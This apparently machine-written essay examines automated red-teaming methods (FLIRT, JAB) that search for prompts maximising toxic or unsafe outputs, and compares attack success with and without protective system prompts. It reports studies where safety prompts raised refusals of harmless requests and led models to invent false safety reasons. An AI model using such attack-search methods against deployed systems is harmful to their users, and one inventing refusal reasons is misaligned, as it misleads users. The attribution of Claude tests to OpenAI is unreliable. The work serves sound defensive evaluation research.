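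FLIRT considers a new prompt for its list only if the prompt has already produced an unsafe output. JAB adopts FLIRT's method of updating the list but doesn't say whether this condition still applies or which of the two outputs would have to be toxic. With a cutoff of 0.5, the prompt in the worked example, whose outputs have toxicities of 0.25 and 0.55, would qualify if one toxic output were enough but not if both had to be toxic. JAB doesn't give a cutoff either, so its percentages of toxic outputs are hard to reproduce exactly.

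Ties are a smaller problem. In the example, two prompts on the updated list share the lowest score, 0.80. FLIRT's rule requires a strictly higher score, so a new prompt scoring 0.80 would not be added, but neither paper says which of the two to replace first. Mehrabi and colleagues also report no results for any weight other than 1.

### FLIRT's results on image generators

Most of the evidence for choosing prompts by score comes from FLIRT's experiments on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Mehrabi and colleagues tested the plain model and four versions with increasingly strong safety settings, using GPT-Neo as the red model. For each of the five, they ran 1,000 rounds from each of three sets of seed prompts and averaged the results. They counted an attack as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the image as unsafe.

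The first three columns of figures below are for the searches that selected prompts by score. The last column is for a separate test, in which Mehrabi and colleagues tried the successful prompts from a search on the plain model on the other versions.

| Version | Successful prompts | Standard deviation across seed sets (points) | Unique prompts | Success of prompts found on the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
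| Plain | 85.2% | 13.5 | 57.1% | 100% |
| Weak safety | 79.4% | 6.5 | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Medium safety | 90.8% | 7.6 | 30.8% | 84.6% |
| Strong safety | 84.6% | 1.9 | 38.1% | 72.1% |
| Maximum safety | 41.0% | 11.9 | 88.8% | 54.7% |

Selecting by score beat the other strategies on every version except the one with maximum safety. On that version, a simple queue, in which each successful prompt replaces the oldest example, reached 46.7%. The queue reached only 54.2% on the plain model, so the choice of examples clearly affected what the red model wrote next.

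That may not be true of every search method. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) changed the judge in PAIR, a different method, and found that the quality of the generated prompts stayed the same. Better judges only helped pick the best prompt afterwards.

The drop from 85.2% to 41.0% with the maximum safety setting can't be attributed to the setting alone, because the prompts also differed between versions, as in JAB's tests with a live red model. The success rate with the medium setting was higher than the plain model's, but this is poor evidence that the setting made the model less safe. Fewer than a third of the prompts in those searches were unique, and a search that keeps repeating one effective prompt can reach a very high rate.

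FLIRT's figures show how well each version resisted an attacker who had 1,000 attempts and learned from the results, but not how a safety setting affects a given prompt.

The last column comes closer to a two-condition test, because the prompts stay the same while the safety setting changes. The success rate falls steadily as the setting gets stronger, with no odd rise at medium. The plain model's 100% is true by definition, since the test included only prompts that had already succeeded on that model. Some of them probably succeeded by chance and would have failed on a second try with the same model, so chance could explain part of the fall to 93.8% under weak safety.

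## Why both conditions are measured

If a tester applies a cutoff and takes one output per condition, every adversarial prompt falls into one of four cases.

| Without the protective prompt | With the protective prompt | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Toxic | The prompt works and the defence doesn't stop it |
| Toxic | Harmless | The model has a weakness that the defence covers |
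| Harmless | Toxic | The defence may have caused the toxic output |
| Harmless | Harmless | The prompt found no weakness in either condition |

An adversarial prompt that produces toxic output in both conditions is the most urgent, because users of the finished product could get that output today. The developer has to rewrite the protective prompt or add another safeguard. If the output is toxic only without the protective prompt, nothing needs fixing yet, but the adversarial prompt is worth keeping so the developer can test it again whenever someone edits the protective prompt or builds a new product on the same model.

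Even when both outputs are harmless, the reason matters. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work from what they see on a screen, distinguishes agents that recognised and refused a planted instruction from agents that ignored it. An agent that didn't recognise the danger might obey a more noticeable instruction.

Toxic output only in the defended condition may mean that the protective prompt backfired, but chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose a prompt causes toxic output 30% of the time in both conditions, so the defence has no effect. With one output per condition, only the undefended output will be toxic 21% of the time, and the defence will seem to have worked. Only the defended output will be toxic another 21% of the time, and the defence will seem to have backfired.

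### The argument for two measurements

Mehrabi and colleagues measured both conditions to capture the effect of the adversarial prompt itself as well as its effect against an improving defence. They don't claim that a search would go wrong with only one condition, and they didn't run JAB with either measurement alone. That stronger claim is an inference, which can be set out as follows:

1. A search should find prompts that get past the current defence, and it should keep finding stronger ones as the defence improves.
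2. Undefended toxicity alone can't distinguish prompts that the defence stops from prompts that get past it.
3. Defended toxicity alone can't distinguish a weak prompt from a strong one that the defence stops.
4. Once the defence stops nearly everything, most defended toxicities are close to zero, which leaves the search little to rank.
5. The search therefore needs both measurements.

In an invented example, prompt A has a toxicity of 0.9 without the defence and 0.0 with it, prompt B has 0.6 and 0.5, and prompt C has 0.1 and 0.0. A search that used only undefended toxicity would prefer A to B, although B is the only prompt that makes the defended model produce toxic output. A search that used only defended toxicity would rank B first but treat A and C as equals, even though A exposes a serious weakness in the undefended model and C does not.

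JAB's results show that a strong defence can leave very few toxic outputs for ranking adversarial prompts. With the best belief, only 0.1% of GPT-Neo's outputs were toxic. At that rate, a search of 100 rounds would have about a 10% chance of producing even one toxic output. Toxicity scores are continuous, so an output scored 0.08 still outranks one scored 0.03, but a difference that small could easily be random variation. Without a belief, nearly half the outputs were toxic, which gives a search many more to compare. The 0.1% is for the finished belief, so the earlier rounds of JAB's own search probably produced toxic outputs more often.

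The undefended measurement only helps at that point if prompts that cause more toxicity without the defence also tend to cause more with it. Otherwise the search would fill its list with prompts like A. This has to be tested, and the result may differ between models and defences. The argument also doesn't show that the two toxicities should be added, or with what weight.

### Early tests with the same prompts in both conditions

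In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested a protective prompt that reminds the model, before and after the user's message, to answer responsibly. They combined 58 jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's safety training, with ten harmful requests. They sent all 580 combinations to four models with and without the reminder, and ran each test five times.

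| Target model | Attack success rate without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |

The team had first removed jailbreak prompts that succeeded at most 20% of the time on ChatGPT without the defence. This makes the success rate on undefended ChatGPT higher than it would be for an ordinary collection of jailbreaks, and the test could easily miss prompts that work mainly when the defence is present.

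The results offer some support for using an attack's strength without the reminder as a guide to its strength with it. On ChatGPT, the harmful requests that succeeded most often without the reminder also tended to succeed most often with it. The rank correlation between the two conditions was about 0.9, based on the published averages for the ten requests. A separate test measured how often attacks made ChatGPT reveal email addresses. For addresses from one company, the reminder cut a single jailbreak prompt's success rate from 62.6% to 21.0%, while a multi-step attack's rate fell only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

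However, each of those ten averages covers 58 jailbreak prompts and five runs. JAB ranks each prompt from only one output in each condition, so the relation could be much weaker for individual prompts.

In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) found cases where results without a protective prompt poorly predicted results with one. They tested eight chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and sampled 20 responses to each request. Averaged over the models, the official Llama 2 safety prompt reduced compliance with harmful requests from 46.9% to 9.8% on the MaliciousInstruct collection, and from 49.4% to 10.3% on 100 requests from AdvBench. When the team added GCG strings taken from attacks on Llama 2 to the AdvBench requests, the safety prompt reduced compliance from 54.1% to 13.3%.

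Without a safety prompt, the model Orca 2 complied with 70% of requests from each of two collections, MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench. With the prompt, it complied with 22% of MaliciousInstruct requests but only 2% of AdvBench requests. Testing only without the prompt would not have revealed this difference.

Defended results alone would have been just as misleading for other models. With the safety prompt, the Llama 2 chat model complied with none of the AdvBench requests, and a version of OpenChat complied with 1%. A developer who saw only these results might conclude that the two models were about equally safe. Without the safety prompt, Llama 2 still complied with none, but OpenChat complied with 78%, so OpenChat's safety in this test depended mostly on the safety prompt.

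A similar problem arises when a developer updates a model. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (2023) repeated the self-reminder test on two versions of ChatGPT. Without the reminder, attacks succeeded 66.4% of the time on the older version and 52.1% on the newer one. With it, the rates were 28.1% and 20.2%. Much of the improvement with the reminder probably came from the model, but someone who measured only that condition might conclude that the reminder had become more effective.

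Zheng and colleagues also studied why safety prompts work. They found that the models' internal states at the end of each input already separated harmful from harmless requests without a safety prompt. Adding one barely increased the separation and mainly moved the states in a direction associated with refusal, for both kinds of request.

That shift can lead a model to refuse more harmless requests. In an earlier set of 200 invented requests, half of them harmful, Llama 2 complied with none of the harmful ones, with or without the safety prompt. Adding the prompt raised its refusals of harmless requests from 4% to 21%. The prompt had no measurable safety benefit for this model, and finding that out required testing both conditions.

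Xie and colleagues suggest that Vicuna gained little from the reminder because the reminder relies on training to follow human values, which Vicuna's developers hadn't given it. Other results make this doubtful as a general rule. Zheng and colleagues tested a different, smaller version of Vicuna, whose compliance on AdvBench fell from 27% to 4%. JAB's beliefs also helped GPT-Neo, which hadn't even been trained to follow instructions. The tests used different prompts, so the wording of the reminder or the choice of attacks could also explain Vicuna's small gain.

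### Smaller and less consistent effects in newer tests

A protective prompt has less room to help a model that already refuses most attacks. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, added safety instructions to the system prompts of six models. Scores changed by +0.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro, +0.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and −0.3 for GPT-5.2 Pro, all too small to mean much without repeated runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.5 points. Guardrails that acted while the agent was working raised every model's score by more than the instructions did, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. The paper's explanation for the small effect of the instructions is that capable models have already learned the relevant behaviour.

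The effect of a safety prompt also depends on the type of attack. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) tested 13 models that could use outside tools, with and without a safety prompt, against 20 types of attack. With the safety prompt, the attack success rate fell by 21.5% for malicious code execution and by 21.4% for theft of login details. It rose by 7.3% for attempts to manipulate which tools a model prefers and by 9.4% for function overlapping, where nine models did worse and two did better.

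The reductions are better supported than the increases. Each was significant at the 1% level, while the two significant increases reached only the 5% level. If the safety prompt had no effect on any of the 20 attack types, about one would still be expected to pass the 5% test by chance. The largest increase, 23.1% for misuse of privileges, wasn't statistically significant, and ten of the 13 models showed no change. An average over all the attack types would hide most of this variation.

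In a chat setting, *PsychoSafe* (2026) found that a safety system prompt moderately reduced a Qwen3.5 model's compliance with harmful requests rewritten in various persuasive styles. Compliance fell from 59.3% to 46.2% when the request came with a logical argument, from 45.2% to 35.0% when it cited evidence, and from 49.4% to 42.4% when it misrepresented its purpose. The three styles ranked in the same order with and without the safety prompt, which again suggests that an adversarial prompt's strength without a defense gives some indication of its strength with one. Further training reduced compliance much more than the safety prompt did.

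*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested three models on harmful tasks whose purpose became clear only when the model combined separate pieces of text. A safety prompt made all three safer. Its effect on 100 harmless but sensitive requests varied, and the paper warns that the prompt may make models refuse more legitimate requests.

Refusals can also become less honest. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), four models used tools to look up records. With a neutral system prompt, they almost never invented a safety reason for failing to provide a record, though they sometimes falsely reported that there was no data. When the researchers added safety language to the system prompt, all four models invented safety reasons more often. A toxicity judge would rate all these outputs harmless, so a tester who compares only toxicity would miss this side effect.

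### Objections to the undefended measurement

The defended rate is the one to report when estimating the harm that one finished product causes today, because people who use the product interact only with the defended model. Undefended toxicity is largely irrelevant to that estimate, but it matters because a model often has other users. Developers can reach many of the same models through an application programming interface (API) and write their own system prompts, or use none. A weakness that one product's protective prompt covers is then open in another product.

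Protection can also weaken within a single conversation. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that a protective system prompt worked well against jailbreaks when the input was short. The researchers suspected that the prompt had to be close to the attack to work, so they put increasing amounts of filler text between the two. The protection declined, and at some lengths the model did worse than with the same filler and no protective prompt. Testing only short prompts in the defended condition would have missed this. The undefended run also needed the filler, because long harmless text can itself make a model less safe.

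A user or developer who controls the system prompt can also replace it with a hostile one. *DecodingTrust* (2023) sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts with two sets of instructions. One had a plain system prompt, and the other encouraged toxic output in both the system prompt and the user's message. Neither set was protective, so the comparison doesn't test a defence, but it shows how much instructions can change the output. The figures give the share of openings that led to at least one toxic output in 25 attempts.

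| Sentence openings | Model | Plain instructions | Hostile instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 toxic openings | GPT-3.5 | 32% | 98% |
| 1,200 toxic openings | GPT-4 | 31% | 100% |
| 1,200 nontoxic openings | GPT-3.5 | 1.2% | 99% |
| 1,200 nontoxic openings | GPT-4 | 0.3% | 100% |

The two models looked nearly equal in the plain condition. Under hostile instructions, GPT-4's worst outputs were more toxic, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.91 on the nontoxic openings, compared with 0.76 for GPT-3.5. Hostile instructions don't always make output more toxic. *XTRUST* (2024) ran a similar comparison in several languages and reported more toxic output under the plain prompt. It attributes this to the models recognising the hostile prompt as an attack.

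Even in the undefended condition, the model keeps its safety training and may have a default system prompt. OpenAI's report on its tests of Claude models describes jailbreak tests as focusing on the robustness of "trained-in safeguards". Undefended toxicity therefore measures how an adversarial prompt affects one particular model with one set of defaults. Mehrabi and colleagues' phrase about the effect of the prompt "itself" is too strong if it is taken to mean a fixed property of the prompt.

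A two-condition test can also show no difference when strong safety training makes attacks fail both with and without a protective prompt. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested web-browsing agents with four versions of a system prompt, ranging from no safety guidance to a warning that all page content was untrusted. One of the four told the agent to follow any instructions it saw on the page. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 4.6 under any version. The paper attributes this resistance to the models' weights, not to defensive prompts.

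That conclusion is plausible for these attacks, but the evidence is limited. Each model had only 24 test episodes, and zero successes in 24 is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 12%. Stronger attacks might have sometimes succeeded without the warning and succeeded less often with it.

Comparing the two conditions is useful even without a neutral baseline. If the model, its default instructions and the sampling settings stay the same, the difference in toxicity estimates what the protective prompt adds to the existing safeguards. A tester should record those safeguards, because the same protective prompt could add more to a model with little safety training.

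Adding any text changes the input, whatever the text says. A tester could control for this with a third condition that uses an unrelated instruction of the same length, but even that control may not be neutral. In *Constitutional adapters*, internal modifications based on unrelated text made the model less resistant to attacks.

The last objection is that two conditions need twice as many outputs as one. In JAB, the extra outputs are few compared with the rest of the search. The more thorough version of JAB tests each new belief on the four seed prompts and all the adversarial prompts generated so far, which takes 5,450 outputs over 100 rounds. The undefended condition adds 100 outputs, or less than 2%. An undefended output also doesn't depend on the belief, so the loop can reuse its score when the belief changes.

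Testing without a protective prompt also adds proportionally less work when a tester compares many protective prompts. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) tested one small model with 100 different system prompts, each against 2,622 attack prompts, or about 262,000 calls to the model. Running the attack prompts once more without a system prompt would have increased that total by 1% and given all 100 versions the same baseline.

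The objection is stronger when a tester has one defence and can generate only a fixed number of outputs. Suppose the limit is 50 outputs per adversarial prompt and the true defended rate is 10%. The standard error of the measured defended rate is about 4 percentage points if all 50 outputs come from the defended condition, and about 6 if half come from the undefended condition. A developer who only needs to know whether a product meets a fixed safety limit may reasonably test only the defended condition.

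### What developers report

AI companies describe their safety tests in the system cards or model cards they publish with new models. In its card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic compares two conditions much like JAB's. It reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat service, claude.ai, helped the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. The improvement appeared in both single messages and longer conversations.

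Anthropic also tested the hacking skills of Claude Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards. Without them, the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the tests, but with them the two performed about equally. The tests measured capability, not toxicity, and the safeguards may include more than a system prompt, but testing only with safeguards would have hidden the difference between the models. Anthropic also tests susceptibility to hostile system prompts, which it lists as one of the few measures on which Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6.

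xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives a less complete comparison. The company put a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks in the system prompt, and reports that these greatly reduced harmful answers and successful attacks. The card's table gives one set of rates for the API and one for the web version, all close to zero for ordinary harmful requests and jailbreaks. It has no matching rates without the system prompt, so readers can't check the size of the reduction. xAI did remove its safeguards when it tested how much the model knew about subjects such as biology and hacking.

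The malicious-use table in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) compares harmful requests sent with and without a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison, which measures the effect of an attack but not of a defence. On AgentDojo, a test in which planted instructions try to divert an agent from its task, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% against Grok 4.20. Neither table gives a rate without safeguards, so a reader can't tell whether the model became easier to divert, the protective instructions became weaker or the test changed.

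## The weight between the two conditions

With D for defended toxicity and U for undefended toxicity, the score that Mehrabi and colleagues use in JAB becomes

S = D + λU

where λ is the weight they call λ₁.

### An exchange rate between the two toxicities

One point of U is worth λ points of D. With λ = 0.5, a prompt that gains 0.2 in U and loses 0.1 in D keeps the same score. With λ = 2, the same gain in U makes up for a loss of 0.4 in D.

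If λ = 0, the score is the defended toxicity D alone, and the loop can skip generating the undefended output. If λ = 1, D and the undefended toxicity U count equally. With a large λ, the ranking depends almost entirely on U, and D only decides between prompts with nearly equal U. For example, when λ = 10, a prompt whose U is more than 0.1 higher than another's always ranks above it, because that lead adds more than 1 to the score and D can't differ by more than 1.

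The highest possible score is 1 + λ, so scores from searches with different weights are on different scales. Dividing each score by 1 + λ gives a weighted average between 0 and 1 and leaves the ranking unchanged. U's weight in that average is a third when λ = 0.5, a half when λ = 1 and three quarters when λ = 3. Anyone who changes λ partway through a search has to recalculate the stored scores, which requires a record of both toxicities.

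The weight doesn't affect every comparison. A prompt with higher toxicity in both conditions scores higher at any positive λ. The weight matters only when one prompt has the higher U and the other has the higher D. If prompt 1 has the higher U and prompt 2 the higher D, they tie when

λ = (D₂ − D₁) / (U₁ − U₂)

Prompt 1 ranks higher above that value, and prompt 2 ranks higher below it.

### Why a high score doesn't mean resistance to the defence

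If D stays the same, the score rises with U. Suppose two prompts both have a defended toxicity of 0.4. The first also has an undefended toxicity of 0.4, so the protective prompt made no difference. The second has an undefended toxicity of 0.9, so the protective prompt removed more than half of its toxicity. With λ = 1, the first scores 0.8 and the second scores 1.3, so the prompt that the defence weakened ranks higher.

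Rewriting the formula shows why:

S = (1 + λ)D + λ(U − D)

U − D is the toxicity that the protective prompt removes. For a given D, every point removed adds λ to the score, so the formula doesn't reward robustness to the defence as such.

This fits JAB's purpose and is a problem only if someone takes a high score to mean that a prompt resists the defence. A negative weight would favour resistant prompts, but it would also favour weak ones. With λ = −1, a prompt with a toxicity of 0 in both conditions would score the same as one with 1 in both. The ratio D/U has a similar fault for single prompts, since 0.02/0.02 equals 0.9/0.9. It is better suited to describing a whole attack.

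### Three prompts and three possible winners

This example uses three new invented prompts. A has U = 0.9 and D = 0.1, so it is strong against the bare model but the defence nearly stops it. B has 0.5 in both conditions. C has U = 0.2 and D = 0.7, so the model's output is more toxic with the protective prompt than without it.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
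| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.80 | C |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 | B |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | A and B |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.10 | A |

C has the highest score when λ is below 2/3, B when it is between 2/3 and 1, and A when it is above 1. The formula for ties gives the boundary between C and B as (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 2/3, and the boundary between B and A as (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1.

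At JAB's setting, λ = 1, A and B tie, so a small measurement error would decide their order. If A's undefended output scored 0.88 instead of 0.90, B would rank higher. But the two prompts call for different responses from a developer, because B gets past the current defence, while A reveals a weakness that the defence mostly covers.

The choice of λ should therefore depend on who will use the results. A developer with one product and a fixed protective prompt has reason to choose a low λ, while a company that supplies a model to many developers has reason to choose a higher one.

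For the argument for measuring both conditions to hold, λ must be above zero, but it doesn't have to be 1. When a strong defence brings most defended toxicities close to zero, even a small weight lets U distinguish between prompts. But if the weight is too small, random variation in D will hide the differences in U. Suppose that D varies by about 0.03 from one output to the next and that prompts typically differ by 0.3 in U. With λ = 0.01, a typical difference in U adds only 0.003 to the score, a tenth of the random variation. With λ = 0.1, it adds 0.03, about as much as the random variation.

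### A prompt that no weight can select

A fourth prompt, E, has U = 0.65 and D = 0.25. None of the others beats it on both measures, because A has a lower D and B and C have a lower U. Yet no weight gives E the highest score.

E's score is 0.25 + 0.65λ. E beats A only if λ is below 0.6 and beats B only if λ is above 5/3, or about 1.67, so no value of λ lets E beat both.

Averaging A and B shows why. If a tester picked A three times in eight and B five times in eight, the average U would be 0.65, the same as E's, and the average D would be 0.35, which is 0.10 higher than E's. Because the score is a weighted sum, the average score would also be 0.10 higher than E's at every λ, so at least one of A and B must score higher than E. A tester has to choose one prompt, but the formula ranks prompts as if an average of two were available.

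A graph with U on the horizontal axis and D on the vertical axis shows the same thing. Points with the same score lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, and λ sets its steepness. The prompt with the highest score is the last one the line touches as it moves outwards. E lies in a dent between A and B, so the line always touches A or B last, whatever its slope.

This limit is well known in multi-objective optimization, the study of choices with several goals. A point is nondominated if no other available point is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Ceyhan (2026) notes in *ParetoChat* that weighted sums generally find only the "supported" nondominated points, those a straight line can reach. A, B and C are supported, but E is not.

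*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) discusses this limit of weighted sums in the design of physical structures, where engineers may want a part to be both light and stiff. If the curve of best trade-offs bulges outwards everywhere, each design on it can be found with some set of weights, but designs on any part that curves inwards can't be found with any weights. In the paper's numerical tests, weighted sums could leave gaps in some parts of the curve and produce clusters of nearly identical designs in others.

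The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to choose extreme solutions, and can reach only the end points when the whole curve bends inwards. The example behaves this way without B. The winner changes directly from C to A at λ = 6/7 (about 0.86), and E, the more balanced prompt, still never wins.

The limit matters less in JAB than in a search for a single best prompt, because the red model's list holds four examples, so A, B, C and E could all be on it. The weight then determines which one the loop replaces when a better prompt arrives. A has the lowest score when λ is below 0.6, E when λ is between 0.6 and 1, and C when λ is above 1. At JAB's setting, C and E tie for the lowest score, at 0.90.

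### Other rules for the same four prompts

A tester can also combine the two toxicities without a weighted sum. The table shows the value that each rule gives the four prompts.

| Rule | A | B | C | E | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of U and D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | B |
| Product, U × D | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.16 | B |
| Maximum of U and D | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 | A |
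| D of at least 0.2, then the highest U | Excluded | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.65 | E |
| Keep every unbeaten prompt | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | All four |

The minimum suits a tester who wants prompts that work whether or not a protective prompt is present. A prompt gets a high value only if both outputs are toxic. This also reduces the effect of a judge that flags harmless text. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, it will flag both outputs of a harmless prompt 0.25% of the time.

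However, a protective prompt usually lowers toxicity, and the minimum is D whenever D is below U. Of the four prompts, only C has a minimum that differs from its defended toxicity. If the defence rarely raises toxicity, the rule would rank prompts nearly the same way as λ = 0, and a strong defence would again leave little difference between their scores.

A weighted minimum is more flexible. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) uses the equivalent rule for costs and shows that varying its weights can recover the whole set of best trade-offs. For the four prompts, taking the smaller of D and 0.4 × U ranks E first at 0.25 and B second at 0.20.

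The product also favours prompts that do well in both conditions, but an increase in either toxicity score raises it. It suits a search that should give no credit to a prompt that fails completely in one condition. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) multiply parts of their scores for a similar reason, although those parts are not defended and undefended toxicity.

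Multiplying the scores makes the product sensitive to small changes in a low score. If A's defended output scored 0.2 instead of 0.1, its product would double from 0.09 to 0.18, and it would move from last place to second. A change of that size can easily be random when scores are near zero. A tester who uses the product needs several outputs per condition, particularly when the defence is strong.

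Some scores combine addition and multiplication. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes StrongREJECT, a judging method that rates how specific and how convincing an answer is. It averages the two ratings but sets the score to zero if the model refused. A two-condition score could use the same structure, for example by adding D and U only when the defended output is toxic.

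The maximum suits a developer who wants a list of every weakness, including those the current defence covers. It selects A, whose undefended toxicity is the highest value in either condition. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related recommendation, that developers deciding what to fix should count every request for which at least one version of an attack succeeds.

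The maximum is also the rule most exposed to a judge's false alarms, because one wrong verdict is enough to flag a harmless prompt. With the same 5% error rate, the judge would flag a harmless prompt in at least one condition 9.75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues warn more generally that selecting among several responses can amplify false positives, and they advise testing the judge together with the selection procedure. When the defence never backfires, the maximum equals U, so the defended output doesn't affect the ranking.

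### A required level of defended toxicity

Another option is to set a minimum D and choose the prompt with the highest U among those that meet it. This suits a developer who has a safety limit for a finished product and wants to know which of the prompts that exceed the limit causes the most toxicity without the defence.

Unlike a weighted sum, this rule can select any of the four prompts, depending on the required level:

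| Required defended toxicity | Selected |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | A |
| Above 0.10, up to 0.25 | E |
| Above 0.25, up to 0.50 | B |
| Above 0.50, up to 0.70 | C |
| Above 0.70 | None |

De Weer and colleagues give the general result that setting a limit on one measure and optimising the other can reach every nondominated solution, including those in a dent. Setting the limit to a solution's own value on the restricted measure selects that solution. For instance, E wins when the required D is exactly 0.25.

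The last row of the table shows the main drawback, which De Weer and colleagues also discuss. If the required level is too high, no prompt qualifies. A strong defence could leave a JAB search with no qualifying prompts for most of its rounds, so the loop would need a fallback, such as ranking by D until some prompts reach the required level. With a required level of 0.5, the rule also excludes a prompt with D = 0.49, however high its U is, even though another output from the same prompt might well pass.

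A similar rule ranks prompts by one measure and uses others only to break ties. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) ranks prompts by how many models they affect and breaks ties using measures of the size of the effect. Toxicity scores have many possible values and rarely tie exactly, so a tester who wanted to rank by D first would have to treat small differences in D as ties.

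### Keeping every unbeaten prompt

The last rule in the first table requires no choice between the conditions. It discards a prompt only if another is at least as toxic in both conditions and more toxic in at least one. It keeps all four prompts. It would discard a fifth prompt with a toxicity of 0.4 in both conditions, because B is more toxic in both.

Keeping the two scores separate suits an archive of test prompts, where someone may later want to select by a different rule. It also fits the reasoning in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which doesn't test a defence but treats a system's safety on plain requests and its robustness under attack as related but separate properties.

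However, a red model's list has a fixed size, while the number of unbeaten prompts varies. If U and D were unrelated, a search of 100 prompts would leave about five unbeaten ones on average, one too many for JAB's four places. There would be fewer if prompts that are strong in one condition were usually strong in the other. The rule can also keep prompts that scored well by luck. The prompt with the highest measured D survives unless another ties with it, even if its U is zero and its D came from one unusual output.

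*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) lets testers favour different qualities in their prompts depending on whether they want to discover risks, collect training data or estimate how often a product fails in real use. The same set of prompts can serve several purposes if the tester records the toxicity each one causes with and without the protective prompt, because a new scoring rule can then be applied without generating new outputs.

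### Equal weights and unequal influence

Setting λ to 1 gives U and D the same weight, but they may not have the same influence on the ranking. If the prompts differ widely in U and hardly at all in D, the order will follow U.

If U and D vary independently, the variance of the score (the square of its standard deviation) is

Var(S) = Var(D) + λ² × Var(U)

Suppose that U has a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts and D has one of 0.05. With λ = 1, they contribute 0.09 and 0.0025 to the variance of the scores, so U accounts for about 97% of it. The contributions would be equal if λ were 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17.

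JAB's published results suggest that the imbalance could be large. If each output counts as 1 when toxic and 0 when not, the toxic rates from the tests with a live red model imply a standard deviation for GPT-Neo of about 0.50 without a belief and 0.03 with the best one. For Falcon Instruct, the standard deviations are about 0.36 and 0.13. Weights of about 0.06 for GPT-Neo and 0.35 for Falcon Instruct would then balance the two conditions.

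These estimates are rough because the rates come from separate runs with different prompts, and the search uses continuous scores instead of zeros and ones. The rates were also measured with finished beliefs. D probably varies more earlier in a search, when the beliefs are weaker, so the same λ could give D a fair amount of influence at the start and very little by the end.

Other weighted formulas can have the same problem. Ceyhan observes that people find weights hard to interpret because the scales of the measures also affect the result. In research on image models, *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) reports that weighting several models equally can let some of them dominate, and adjusts the weights as the process runs.

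The faster of JAB's two methods for scoring beliefs uses a second weight, λ₂. The method averages a belief's results on four seed prompts, then adds λ₂ times the belief's result on one new adversarial prompt. Mehrabi and colleagues set λ₂ to 1 as well, so the new prompt counts as much as the four seeds together, or four times as much as any one of them.

A tester could divide U and D by their standard deviations before adding them, or replace each toxicity with the prompt's rank in that condition, but neither is clearly better than leaving the scores alone. If D barely varies because the defence stops nearly everything, most of the remaining differences may be chance, and rescaling would give them half the weight in the ranking. A difference of 0.02 in defended toxicity would also greatly affect the score, although it makes no practical difference to a user.

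Equal influence is therefore a poor goal in itself. It is more useful to measure how closely the combined ranking at a given λ matches the rankings by U and by D. If the combined ranking is almost identical to the ranking by U, the defended output adds little to the search.

Ceyhan's system takes a similar approach to choosing weights. People look at candidate solutions and say in ordinary language what they would change, and a language model turns the request into new settings. A tester using a two-condition score could compare the prompts selected at several values of λ and choose the weight whose selections best fit the purpose.

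### Evidence that weights change a search

The clearest evidence comes from FLIRT, where Mehrabi and colleagues varied the weights on other objectives. In one experiment on image generators, they kept the weight on effectiveness at 1 and increased the weight on variety. The red model then produced a larger share of unique prompts, but a smaller share of its prompts succeeded.

In another experiment, they added an objective that favours mildly worded prompts, which a filter on the user's text would be less likely to catch. They compared a weight of 0, which switches the objective off, with a weight of 0.5. In the table, "toxic prompts" refers to the wording of the prompts, and "successful prompts" to the resulting images.

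| Version of Stable Diffusion | Toxic prompts, weight 0 | Toxic prompts, weight 0.5 | Successful prompts, weight 0 | Successful prompts, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.7% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 53.6% |
| Weak safety | 43.6% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 98.2% |
| Medium safety | 11.5% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 72.7% |
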